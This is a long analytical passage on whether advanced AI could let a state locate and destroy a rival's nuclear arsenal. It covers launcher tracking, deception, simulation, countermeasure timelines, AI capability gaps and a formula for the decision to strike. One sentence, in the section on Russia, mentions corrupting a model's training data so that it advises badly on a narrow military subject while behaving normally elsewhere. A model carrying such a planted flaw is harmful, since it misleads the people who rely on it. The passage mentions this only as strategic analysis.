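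Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* describes China's strategy of "first strike uncertainty", which aims to prevent an enemy from being confident that a first strike would succeed completely. Under this strategy, China could deter an attack without being sure that it could retaliate, as long as its enemy could not rule out retaliation. But Wu adds that the uncertainty has to be high enough to deter, so a very capable attacker could still defeat the strategy.

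These models describe arsenals that no longer exist. Sauer's letter puts the Chinese force of the time at 80 to 130 nuclear weapons, 30 of which could be used at intercontinental range. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance against each of 30 independent targets would have a 74 per cent chance of destroying them all. China now has 475 intercontinental launchers. If all of them were loaded, the same attacker's chance of destroying them all would be under 1 per cent.

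More recent work has often modelled a single task in detail, as MacDonald did for mobile launchers and Stefanick did for submarines. Such studies can use more realistic physics, but multiplying their results together would ignore the links between tasks. For example, a leak that sends mobile launchers out of their garrisons would probably also send more submarines to sea.

### Why nobody can test the whole plan

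Fearon argues that even AGI could not reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success. The strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to work together, involving sensors, missiles and the people who operate them. Replacing the people with machines would add hardware and software that could fail. Fearon contrasts the strike, which happens only once, with a national air traffic system, which is also very complex but runs every day, so its operators can learn from experience.

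An attacker would have to run a plan 59 times without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it works at least 95 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that a weapon system destroys at least 99.983 per cent of its targets would take about 17,500 trials without a miss. The attacker could run some tests on individual missiles and sensors, but it could not rehearse the complete strike even once against the real enemy.

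A complex operation can succeed on its first attempt. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope had more than 300 parts whose individual failure could have ended its mission, and it unfolded correctly on its only attempt. A military plan can also include backups, so most of Fearon's thousands of steps would not be single points of failure. But NASA could test the telescope's parts on the ground, and nobody was trying to make them fail.

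The target state may already have broken into the attacker's computers. Fearon points out that a military often can't tell whether a malfunction is an accident or the work of an enemy. Better hacking tools could therefore make both sides less confident in any complicated operation. This doubt would be less of a restraint if only one side had AI good enough to find all the intrusions in its own systems.

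An AI system might estimate a 99 per cent chance that a disarming strike would succeed. Lalwani asked in the 80,000 Hours interview whether a president would believe a system that reported the location of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A probability estimate is worth trusting if past events given the same probability happened about that often. Weather forecasters can check this every day, but an attacker has no record of earlier disarming strikes. Asking the system to explain its estimate may not show whether it is reliable, because even engineers find it hard to trace how a generative AI model reaches a conclusion, as Lonergan notes.

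### Random choices

AI might predict where mobile missile launchers will go by learning how their crews behave. Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, mentions analysts who expect AI to exploit the routines and doctrine that govern how these launchers disperse. People who try to act unpredictably still tend to fall into patterns, such as avoiding the place they used last time.

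A crew can defeat this kind of prediction by rolling dice to choose its hiding place. With 20 equally good places, an attacker that did not see the move has a 5 per cent chance of guessing correctly, however intelligent its AI is. If the crews of a dozen launchers choose separately, the chance of guessing every location is about one in 4 million billion. Dice are safer than a computer program that produces "random" numbers, because such a program usually follows a rule that an enemy could steal or perhaps work out.

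But the attacker could strike every hiding place instead of guessing. If each of the dozen launchers has its own 20 hiding places, 240 warheads could cover them all, and the United States has more than enough. Randomisation therefore forces the attacker to use many more weapons or to watch the launchers continuously. It gives little protection to a state with few hiding places, and it works best with cover and decoys, which keep the attacker from seeing which places were chosen.

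### Whether computers can combine the evidence

Geist makes a more general argument against disarming strikes. Such a strike would rely on sensor fusion, the combining of readings from many kinds of sensor to find or identify one object. He argues that no computer can be counted on to do this well enough, for two reasons that Lin explains in his review.

First, the data may be wrong. Suppose radar shows a launcher in one valley, while an intercepted message places it 100 kilometres away. More reports will help only if the attacker knows which kinds to trust, and it can't work that out entirely from the same unreliable data, some of which the enemy may have forged. In an interview published by the Missouri radio station KBIA (2023), Geist said that nobody can make up for missing knowledge "just by buying a bigger computer".

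Geist's second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. If a satellite takes two images of the same 30 similar trucks, ten minutes apart, there are about 3 × 10³² ways to match the trucks in the first image to those in the second. But a standard method can find the best match almost instantly, without trying every combination.

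A third image gives more information about each truck's path, but it also raises the number of combinations to about 7 × 10⁶⁴. The general problem of matching three or more sets is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case of such a problem quickly. Extra data can therefore make the attacker's calculation harder. Lin stresses that time is the main constraint, since an answer is useless if it arrives after the trucks have moved.

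Faster computers would not make it possible to try every combination. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists Bremermann's limit among the constraints that would apply even to a superintelligence. This physical limit caps computation at about 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of computer. A one-kilogram machine running at that speed would need more than ten million years to check every way of matching 30 trucks across three images.

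Fearon also cites *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), in which Geist and his RAND colleague Alvin Moon discuss limits from both physics and computational complexity. The physical limits matter little here, since today's computers are nowhere near them. *From AGI to ASI* also lists incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements as limits on what any intelligence can predict or control, and these matter much more for a disarming strike.

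### How strong the computational argument is

The argument from complexity is weaker than it appears, because an attacker doesn't have to solve every possible case. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that complexity theory is of no practical use for judging the limits of AI, since its results mainly concern completely general methods applied to ever larger problems. Real problems usually have structure that a program can use.

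If the 30 trucks are on ten separate roads, with three on each, no truck could have switched places with one on another road. The program then has to check only 36 combinations per road, or 360 in total. Lin similarly distinguishes the worst possible battlefield from an average one. He says a system that handles average cases well would be very useful if its designers could be sure that a commander would never face the worst case.

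The target state can make that assurance hard to give. It can send launchers into heavy traffic, build vehicles that look alike, or have several trucks enter a tunnel together and leave in a different order. A few confusing cases may be enough to save some launchers, even if they fall short of the mathematical worst case.

Programs can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less computation, and for some problems they can guarantee how close it is to the best one. This is good enough for most military purposes, but an error of 1 per cent in a list of 300 targets leaves three untouched. The guarantee applies to the program's score, which may not reflect where the launchers are. Two ways of matching trucks across images can receive almost the same score while placing the launchers on different roads.

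Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, add that a defender could exploit the shortcuts in an approximate method. For example, if a tracking program assumes that trucks don't reverse direction without stopping, a truck crew that learns this can deliberately break the assumption. The attacker can change its program in response, so the defender's advantage might not last.

Geist also cites past predictions that failed. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, said that in the first quarter of the next century it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. That quarter-century has passed, and no military can do it. This failure is a good reason to be sceptical of similar promises about AI, but it does not prove that a theoretical limit was responsible, since cost, clouds and a shortage of satellites could also explain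 it.

These points suggest that computational limits would not stop an AI from locating most of an arsenal. Missing information is the more serious obstacle, as when a launcher is disguised as an ordinary truck.

### Whether AI helps deception more than detection

Geist also argues that AI will help the side that hides at least as much as the side that searches. Geist and Blumenthal base this partly on generative adversarial networks, in which one program creates fakes, a second tries to identify them, and both improve by competing. The technique is best known for producing realistic pictures of people who don't exist, but it could also generate false radar or radio signatures of military vehicles.

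The two programs improve together, so the technique doesn't automatically favour the faker. Geist and Blumenthal think the hider wins because it has better data. A state can measure its own launchers from every angle and in every kind of weather, while its rival must learn from incomplete observations, some of which may be false. The hider can also mix fake signals into its ordinary radio traffic for years, so the rival trains its AI on bad examples. Lin adds that a target state can test its countermeasures on a simulated attack, because it knows its own forces much better than the attacker does.

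Deception can also work by confusing the attacker without making it believe anything false. Geist and Blumenthal describe an AI-generated picture that resembles a room at first glance but contains no recognisable objects. A military might produce the same effect by arranging decoys, false signals and real equipment so that neither people nor machines can make sense of the scene. An AI system that planned such scenes would be what Geist calls a "fog of war machine". An Insight Turkey review of Geist's book says he would combine deepfakes, radar deception and false signals with an attempt to overload the enemy's analysts.

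One successful deception may be enough for the target state, so the number of deceptions matters too. Suppose the target state runs 20 independent deceptions, each protecting one launcher, and the attacker's AI has a 95 per cent chance of seeing through each. Its chance of seeing through all 20 is only 36 per cent.

This theory has some weaknesses. Unless the target state can insert data into the attacker's networks, it cannot rely on generated images and has to build physical decoys that look right to radar, cameras and heat sensors at the same time, and move them convincingly. The attacker can also learn from years of peacetime observation, when the target may be less careful. If the attacker has much better AI, it may understand the target's deceptions better than the target's own engineers do.

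Militaries already expect deception when they search for targets, and they train against it. According to Defense One, a Chinese air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills in August 2023, so pilots had to practise telling them apart. A Chinese study from 2024 considers how underwater drones could ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. However, finding one ship among decoys is much easier than finding every weapon in an arsenal.

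*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, treats hiding against finding as one of the basic contests in war. It recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI for deception. The report develops Geist's argument, but Geist co-wrote it, so it is not independent confirmation.

Geist's theory does not guarantee that a particular arsenal is safe. The target state cannot be sure that its deceptions will fool the attacker, and Geist and Blumenthal accept that deception gives no protection against a warhead that lands in the right place. They expect a "more jittery world", in which neither side can judge its own strength. The theory is a better reason for an attacker to doubt that a strike would succeed than for the target state to feel secure.

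### Checking a simulation against an enemy who is hiding things

An attacker that cannot rehearse a strike could simulate it instead. After its last nuclear explosive test in 1992, the United States relied for decades on computer models to judge whether its warheads still worked. This is a serious argument against the view that nobody would trust an untested system. But engineers could check those models against records of more than 1,000 earlier explosions, and the physics of a warhead stays the same. An attacker would have no comparable record of disarming strikes, and the defender could deliberately change its behavior to mislead the attacker.

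AI can make simulations of war much more detailed. The Heritage Foundation (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to generate nuclear scenarios based on a tabletop exercise about a conflict with China. Each run randomly varied factors such as alliance cohesion, leaders' appetite for risk and the balance of conventional forces. One group of scenarios gave the United States a larger nuclear arsenal, and another began with a Chinese nuclear strike on Guam.

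Varying the assumptions shows which of them affect the result most, but not whether the list of assumptions is complete. If every run leaves out a hidden group of launchers, doing 10,000 runs will only repeat the mistake and may make the answer look more precise than it is. Fearon accepts that AGI might improve such models, but he thinks it would be very difficult to tell whether its forecasts were better or badly misleading.

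An attacker can check parts of a simulation. It can search for its own submarines and trucks, whose positions it knows. It can run its tracking program on Cold War data and compare the results with what archives later revealed. It can also use the program to predict where a foreign launcher will be the next day, then check the prediction against that day's images. A program that passed thousands of such tests would deserve considerable confidence, and these tests are the best answer to the claim that tracking is untestable.

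All these tests have gaps. The attacker's own forces may behave differently from the enemy's, and Cold War archives describe older technology. The daily predictions cover only launchers the attacker has already found. A launcher it has never seen does not count as a miss, because the attacker does not know it exists.

An attacker could estimate how many launchers it has missed by using a method biologists use to count animals they can't all see. Suppose radar finds 90 launchers, radio intercepts find 80, and 72 appear on both lists. The intercepts found 80 per cent of the launchers that radar found. If the two methods are independent, the intercepts probably found about 80 per cent of the whole force, which would then be about 100 launchers. The two lists together contain 98, so the attacker can estimate that it is missing two.

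The estimate fails if some launchers avoid both methods. If ten more launchers stayed silent in tunnels, they would appear on neither list, and the attacker would still calculate a total of 100. This error is likely because a crew careful enough to avoid radar will probably also avoid using its radio.

The attacker could learn about such launchers only from a source that does not depend on seeing or hearing them, such as an official with access to the target state's records. That official could supply the missing number but might be a double agent.

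## Countermeasures and the speed of adaptation

An attacker that knew where every launcher was today could not rely on that knowledge next year, because by then the target state might have dug tunnels, bought decoys or changed its patrols. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is probably how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage compared with how quickly the threatened states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, the target state faces a window of vulnerability, a period when its countermeasures lag behind the attacker's new capability.

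The length of the window is the time the target state takes to notice and respond, minus the time the attacker takes to build something usable, with both counted from a breakthrough in AI. The table uses invented figures to show how much this length can vary.

| Situation | Attacker needs | Target notices after | Target then needs | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large visible system, alert target | 48 months | 12 months | 24 months | None |
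| Large visible system, slow target | 48 months | 24 months | 36 months | 12 months |
| Better analysis of existing data | 6 months | 30 months | 3 months | 27 months |

A window for disarmament can open even if AI progress is slow, because the threatened government may spend years ignoring the threat or arguing about the budget for countermeasures. The Soviet Union, for example, took until the 1980s to quiet the submarines that the United States had been following.

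### The cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale's case for a long window is mainly about money. The cost-exchange ratio is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spends on missiles. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the defender would need to spend only ten cents.

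He adds that past arms races ended because both sides faced similar costs and eventually wanted to stop. A state with much better AI would have less reason to stop, because each round would cost it less than it cost its rival.

The argument holds only if AI makes weapons about ten times cheaper. Pimpale supports this assumption with the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

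| Type of spending | Share at the two companies | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers' pay and analysis, plus propellant, test sites and hardware |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance |
| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Welding, assembly, launches, quality control, materials and bought parts |

Even if AI eliminated the first two categories of cost, the companies would still have 31 to 51 per cent of their present costs, so their products would be two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to eliminate between two-thirds and four-fifths of the third category, which includes most of the physical work.

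Pimpale argues that much of the third category is actually office work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, spread over a small number of sales. He expects even larger savings on military equipment, because it needs more paperwork and staff with security clearances, whereas a government would have to clear an AI system only once.

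The star tracker illustrates hidden design costs, but mass production would remove much of that cost per tracker without AI. Suppose the parts cost $5,000 and each tracker's share of design and testing is $95,000. If the maker sold ten times as many, that share would fall to $9,500 and the tracker would cost $14,500. Better AI could then save at most another $9,500. A rival with ordinary AI could get the first saving of $85,500 per tracker by ordering in bulk.

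Some costs would hardly change. In Pimpale's longer study, AI cuts the price of a ground-based interceptor from $70 million to $3 million. But the interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and he expects AI to save little on concrete and manual labour. The combined price falls less than fourfold, from $91 million to $24 million. He suggests keeping several interceptors together to share the cost of a silo.

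The ratio also depends on how many interceptors it takes to stop one missile. Each solid-fuel missile in a quick salvo would require about 1,600 interceptors in orbit. At Pimpale's price of $200,000 each, including launch, those would cost about $320 million. If a missile cost $30 million and every missile survived to be fired, the target state could force the attacker to spend more than ten dollars for each dollar of its own.

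But most missiles would not survive the first strike. If the strike destroyed 90 per cent of them, the target state would have to build ten missiles, at a cost of $300 million, to have one more left to fire, and the two sides would spend about the same. If it destroyed 99 per cent, the attacker would spend about 11 cents for each dollar the target state spent. These figures leave out the cost of the strike. Cheap interceptors therefore help most when the attacker can find and destroy nearly all the missiles before launch, and they can't make up for a poor first strike.

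### From a design to a working force

In his longer study, Pimpale estimates that an attacker could develop a usable disarming capability two to five years after gaining a sufficient AI lead. Two years looks too short even on his own assumptions, because he allows three to five years for the missile defence alone.

Factories and launch sites would have to work extremely fast to meet this schedule. Building 100,000 interceptors in three years would mean finishing about 91 a day, and putting them into orbit would take nearly one Starship flight a day. By comparison, SpaceX has about 10,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, and it began launching them in 2019. If the work took five years instead, the first interceptors would be wearing out as the last ones reached orbit.

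Testing also limits how much AI can speed up weapons development. Pimpale cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing by which the parts of a job that haven't been sped up limit how fast the whole job can go. Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, with six for design and analysis and four for building and testing. If AI did the design and analysis ten times faster, the programme would take 4.6 years, and even if AI did them instantly, it would still take four.

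Armed forces then have to learn to use what the factories deliver. Winter-Levy expects testing, new doctrine and bureaucratic change to take much longer than the technical breakthrough, especially when a mistake could provoke the attack the government fears. He doesn't estimate the delay, which he expects to vary greatly between states and leaders. The attacker's government might hurry these steps for a programme it considered decisive. The target state could also have a slow bureaucracy, but many of the countermeasures available to it require only an order to existing forces.

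### What the target state can do in the meantime

The table compares how long each side's measures would take. The estimates are mostly Pimpale's.

| Measure | Side | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send out submarines and mobile launchers that are ready | Target | Hours to days |
| Cover remote roads with metal mesh and cloth | Target | Weeks to months |
| Build a system to find submarines | Attacker | 2–4 years |
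| Build a large missile defence | Attacker | 3–5 years |
| Design and build a new class of submarine | Target | 5–7 years |

**More patrols.** If China had enough trained crews and spare parts to match the American patrol rate, it could keep three or four missile submarines at sea instead of about one. In Stefanick's search model, ten attack submarines have about a 60 per cent chance of finding a single missile submarine within 60 days. With three at sea, the chance of finding them all would fall to about 23 per cent, even if no attack submarine had to stop searching to follow the first one it found.

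States can also raise their alert levels quickly. China could keep warheads on more of its missiles and some launchers away from their garrisons, which would protect it against a surprise attack, the kind to which it is most exposed. The United States could return its bombers to alert. These measures cost little compared with a satellite constellation, but they wear out crews and equipment and raise the risk of an accident.

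Adding warheads and launchers takes longer, but states know how to do it. China added 320 silos in about five years without help from advanced AI. Pimpale accepts that a build-up would work in the short term, because the attacker would have to expand its own forces to match. He expects it to fail later, when the attacker's costs have fallen and the target state's have not.

States are already expanding their arsenals for other reasons. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to increase the number of strategic weapons they deploy. An attacker that began preparing now would therefore have to plan against the larger forces of 2029 or 2031.

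### How a contest over mobile launchers might go

Pimpale's longer study traces one series of measures and countermeasures. The attacker first launches radar and camera satellites, which can see trucks in the open. The target state covers its remote roads with mesh and opaque cloth, which block both. The attacker then launches satellites that use lasers to detect engine exhaust leaking through the cloth. The target state responds with sealed tunnels that clean the exhaust, or with electric trucks that draw power from a rail.

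By the end, mobile launchers have lost much of their appeal to the target state, since a cheap truck that could use any road now needs a private tunnel network. Pimpale notes that the result resembles schemes the United States considered and abandoned for its MX missile in the 1980s. He expects an attacker with better AI to go through such cycles faster than its rival.

That advantage would be greatest in design. The first countermeasure takes weeks or months, while the exhaust-detecting satellites needed to counter it take years of work and have to be launched into orbit. The tunnels are slow and expensive to build, so the target state could be vulnerable to a disarming strike at that stage. But it can start digging when it first hears of the new satellites, and it can protect a few launchers before the rest.

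### Visible and hidden preparations

Large, visible projects give a rival time to respond. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that even the Trump administration's optimistic three-year schedule for Golden Dome would be long enough for a rival to add warheads or sabotage the project.

Advances in satellite image analysis, codebreaking and finding software flaws give no such warning, because they can all happen inside data centres. If states adapt mainly when they see a threat, these advances are the easiest way for a long window to open.

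But an attacker that relied only on hidden methods would have to strike with the forces it already had. The United States, for example, has only 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, so one overlooked submarine could defeat the plan.

An attacker could try to keep the analysis secret while it built the missile defence in the open, but the secret may not last long enough. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month that the target state learns of the new method or happens to change the habit that the method exploits. The chance that the method still works is then about 54 per cent after a year and 16 per cent after three years, when the missile defence might be ready. The real chance would probably be lower, because the visible construction would make the target state more careful.

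A hidden capability is of little use for making threats. Pimpale's open route depends on persuading the rival that resistance is hopeless, but an attacker that explained how it found the launchers would also tell the rival what to fix.

The target state can prepare for a threat it can't see. Nikita Lalwani recommended that governments, however fast they expect AI to progress, review their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, especially in computer networks. A state could also use AI to search satellite images for its own launchers. If its AI were nearly as good as the attacker's, it would find many of the same clues, though the state would have to guess what the attacker's secret sensors collect.

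### What AI agents can do now

Pimpale's longer study describes the AI of 2026 as able to complete one-hour software tasks with 80 per cent accuracy. It forecasts that AI will handle tasks of several days in the early 2030s, but AI is advancing faster than that.

The figures come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and rates a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. In March 2026, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed about half the time at software tasks of about 12 hours. She had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year and by March already thought this too low. The measurement was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

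METR added longer tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

The difference from Pimpale's figure is partly due to the required success rate, since an AI can do longer tasks if it only has to succeed half the time. But even if AI could reliably do only one-hour tasks in early 2026, four doublings would take it to 16 hours, or two working days, in a little over 14 months. Pimpale expected AI to reach that level in the early 2030s, but on this trend it would do so by about the middle of 2027.

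AI progress is less certain in work that a computer cannot check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The training method behind recent gains in coding and mathematics is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

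Much hardware engineering falls into the second group. A program can test new image-sorting software in minutes, but engineers may need months to find out whether an underwater drone keeps working in salt water. AI will therefore probably improve the hidden parts of a disarming strike before the visible ones. This makes a window of advantage in intelligence more likely in the next few years, but it doesn't speed up the arrival of a complete missile defence by as much.

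Faster progress alone also doesn't give either side a lead. If American and Chinese AI both reach Pimpale's threshold in 2027 instead of 2032, the attacker and the state designing countermeasures can both begin five years earlier.

### The size of the lead

The best public evidence about the lead comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared their scores with those of the best models that the public can use but not download. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind at its release a month earlier, so the gap grows between releases and shrinks with each new model.

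Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's task lengths instead and found in September that open models were about 4.4 months behind. It also found that they were catching up, with task lengths doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates had continued, the gap would have closed in about 11 months.

Both estimates are smaller than the seven-month American lead in Pimpale's longer study. If the attacker led by three months, China would have AI as good as the attacker's original system by the time the attacker was an eighth of the way through even a two-year programme. The attacker's AI would also have improved by then, but China would not need the best model to design decoys or find flaws in its own networks.

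However, the gap between public models may differ from the true lead. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true American lead is the public gap plus the number of months American laboratories are ahead of their own releases, minus the same number for Chinese laboratories. If American laboratories were six months ahead of their releases and Chinese laboratories two, a public gap of three months would mean a true lead of seven. Nobody has published reliable figures for both countries.

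The public gap also depends on American companies selling access to their models. A laboratory can train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation. According to Pimpale, Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies, including Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, tried this with Anthropic's model Claude. If American companies kept their strongest models for internal or military use, their rivals would lose this source of training data and the lead might grow.

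Spies could partly replace it. Pimpale thinks that someone with inside access could easily pass on research ideas, but that stealing a whole model would be harder because its files may fill several terabytes. He also notes how quickly competitors copied OpenAI's o1, which reasoned at length before answering. Raschka's comparison puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of the same kind, 130 days behind o1 when it was released.

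### If AI progress becomes much faster

A three-month lead would matter more in a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, a three-month lead means the leader's AI can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's can. If it doubled every month, the leader's AI could do tasks eight times as long.

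AI has begun to speed up its own development. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week study of this at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

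Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, considered what would happen if the acceleration compounded. She writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

The lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than its rival. Suppose the United States starts three months ahead and China continues at the old pace. After a year at double speed, the American lead would equal 15 months of progress at the old pace. After a year at 1.4 times the old pace, it would be about eight months, and at 1.1 times, about four. These figures are probably too high, since Chinese laboratories can also use AI in their research. The public record does not show the lead widening so far. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, and its successor was 64 days behind at its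 own.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* uses a Cold War hypothetical to argue that rapid technological advances could be dangerous. If the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines, the post argues that American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify. In reality, according to the post, each advance came slowly enough for the other side to respond.

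The comparison assumes the missiles are already built and tested. A superintelligent AI might design such a force in a week, but people or robots would still have to build and test it, and the target state could spread out its launchers in a day. Winter-Levy expects physical, political and institutional limits to remain in a fast takeoff, though he says nobody can know how long they would hold. Lalwani was more cautious and said a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus". The limits Winter-Levy describes constrain hidden capabilities the least.

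### China, Russia and smaller nuclear states

China is the hardest of these targets to outpace. It has its own AI industry, and Pimpale thinks its greater industrial capacity will matter more the longer the race lasts. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that China needs only enough countermeasures to make an attacker unsure of success. The attacker's doubt would give China time to build more countermeasures, which would make the attacker even less sure. China's main weakness is its relaxed peacetime posture, but its leaders could correct much of that within weeks.

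Russia has a much larger deployed force but little AI of its own. As of December 2026, it can download a model that is about three months behind the best, so Pimpale's assumption that Russia's models will be several years behind looks wrong. Russia would still need enough advanced chips to run the model at scale, and Chinese companies could stop releasing their best models. A downloaded model might also contain hidden faults. Pimpale describes how a state could corrupt training data so that a model gave poor advice on a narrow military subject but performed normally elsewhere.

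Russia's greater difficulty would be building what its AI designed. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's. For the next few years, Russia can rely on silo missiles that can launch within minutes and on several kinds of mobile forces. Over a longer period, a state that can't replace its satellites, submarines and warning radars as fast as its rival improves its own would face wider and more frequent windows of vulnerability. According to the forum post, the leading states might simply outgrow Russia until it collapsed politically, as the Soviet Union did.

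Smaller nuclear states have the least room for error, but they gain the most from each addition to their forces. The table assumes that an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others.

| Launchers | Chance that the attacker destroys them all |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 132 (China's mobile intercontinental force) | 0.1% |

A country with ten launchers could cut the attacker's chance of complete success by almost two-thirds by building 20 more. North Korea might manage this, even though Winter-Levy puts the combined American and South Korean economies at about a thousand times the size of its own. It would struggle much more to keep up with a long series of new sensors that each required a different countermeasure.

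A second British submarine on patrol would help if the attacker sometimes lost track of one by chance, but much less if a new sensor could find every submarine of the same design. Britain also has only four missile submarines and could not easily keep two at sea all the time.

Small states can adapt somewhat faster with help from a stronger ally. China could give North Korea decoys, warning of satellite passes or help repairing its command networks, and the United States could do the same for Britain. An attacker would then need a lead over the ally as well as the target.

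## Whether a leader would strike, and the effects of fearing it

A government whose rival was in a window of vulnerability would still have to decide whether a strike was worth the risk. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon guesses that a planned attack is unlikely even if AI makes leaders more optimistic that it would succeed. He sees few situations in which they would expect to gain enough from it, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

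### A rule for deciding whether to strike

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a simple formula for deciding whether to strike. The paper is mainly about the race to build AGI and uses a nuclear standoff as a comparison.

Suppose a first strike has a probability *p* of success and wins a prize worth *V*. If it fails, retaliation does damage *D* to the attacker. The attack itself costs *I*, whether or not it works. If waiting is safe and worth zero, a strike pays off on average only if *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* is greater than zero, which means that

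*V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*

The table shows how large the prize has to be if the attack costs 1.

| Chance of success | Prize needed if retaliation costs 100 | Prize needed if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 102 | 1,002 |
| 90% | 12 | 112 |
| 99% | 2 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 1.1 | 2 |

A strike with even odds of success is worthwhile only if the gain would be slightly larger than the damage from retaliation. With a 99 per cent chance of success, a gain one-fiftieth the size of that damage is enough. The decision therefore depends heavily on the leader's confidence, but it is hard to tell a 90 per cent chance from a 99 per cent chance when the strike cannot be rehearsed.

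### What the rule leaves out

Tan's formula has only two outcomes, complete success and full retaliation. In practice, a strike might leave the target state with three warheads or with 300. If a failed strike brought damage of 10 instead of 100, a leader with a 90 per cent chance of success would need a prize of only about 2.

The formula also assumes that leaders are risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 cities as equal to the certain loss of one. Most governments would probably give up a great deal to avoid even a small chance of national destruction. Some leaders might be less cautious, especially if they expected to lose power or their lives without a war.

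Even a successful strike could bring the attacker heavy losses. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would let a state impose its will with almost no losses of its own. A state whose advantage was only decisive might conclude that subduing China would waste resources and destroy valuable trade. If its economy was already growing much faster than China's, it might also get most of what it wanted by waiting.

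A leader whose advantage is still growing has a reason to delay a strike, because an improvement from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the prize needed from 12 to 2. If the advantage is about to disappear, the leader has a reason to hurry.

Waiting is also dangerous if the rival may strike first. If *W* is the expected loss from waiting, the prize needed falls to (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D* − *W*)/*p*. With a 90 per cent chance of success and the table's lower figure for retaliation, the prize needed reaches zero when *W* is 11. So a leader would strike even with nothing to gain if they saw more than an 11 per cent chance that the rival would attack and do damage of 100. The rival can make the same calculation, and each side's preparations then give the other more reason to attack, which is the mutual fear that worries Fearon.

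### Whether a few surviving weapons are enough to deter

Strategists have long disagreed about how much retaliation it takes to deter an attack. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in 1969 that political leaders would regard any decision that led to the loss of even one of their cities to a hydrogen bomb as a catastrophic blunder. On this view, reducing retaliation from 50 warheads to three would make little difference to a leader's decision whether to strike.

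Supporters of damage limitation reply that being hit by three warheads instead of 50 could save tens of millions of lives. They argue that if a war is coming anyway, a government has a duty to reduce the harm to its people. They add that a state's promises to defend its allies are more believable if it expects to suffer less.

Much of this disagreement depends on how likely war already is. If a first strike would leave the rival with three warheads to fire back, a leader who expects peace would be choosing to suffer three nuclear explosions instead of none. But if the rival might attack with 50 warheads, the expected number of explosions from waiting is 50 times the probability of that attack, so striking first reduces the expected number once the probability exceeds 6 per cent. Bundy's argument is persuasive for an attack out of the blue, but striking to limit damage becomes more tempting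 in a severe crisis.

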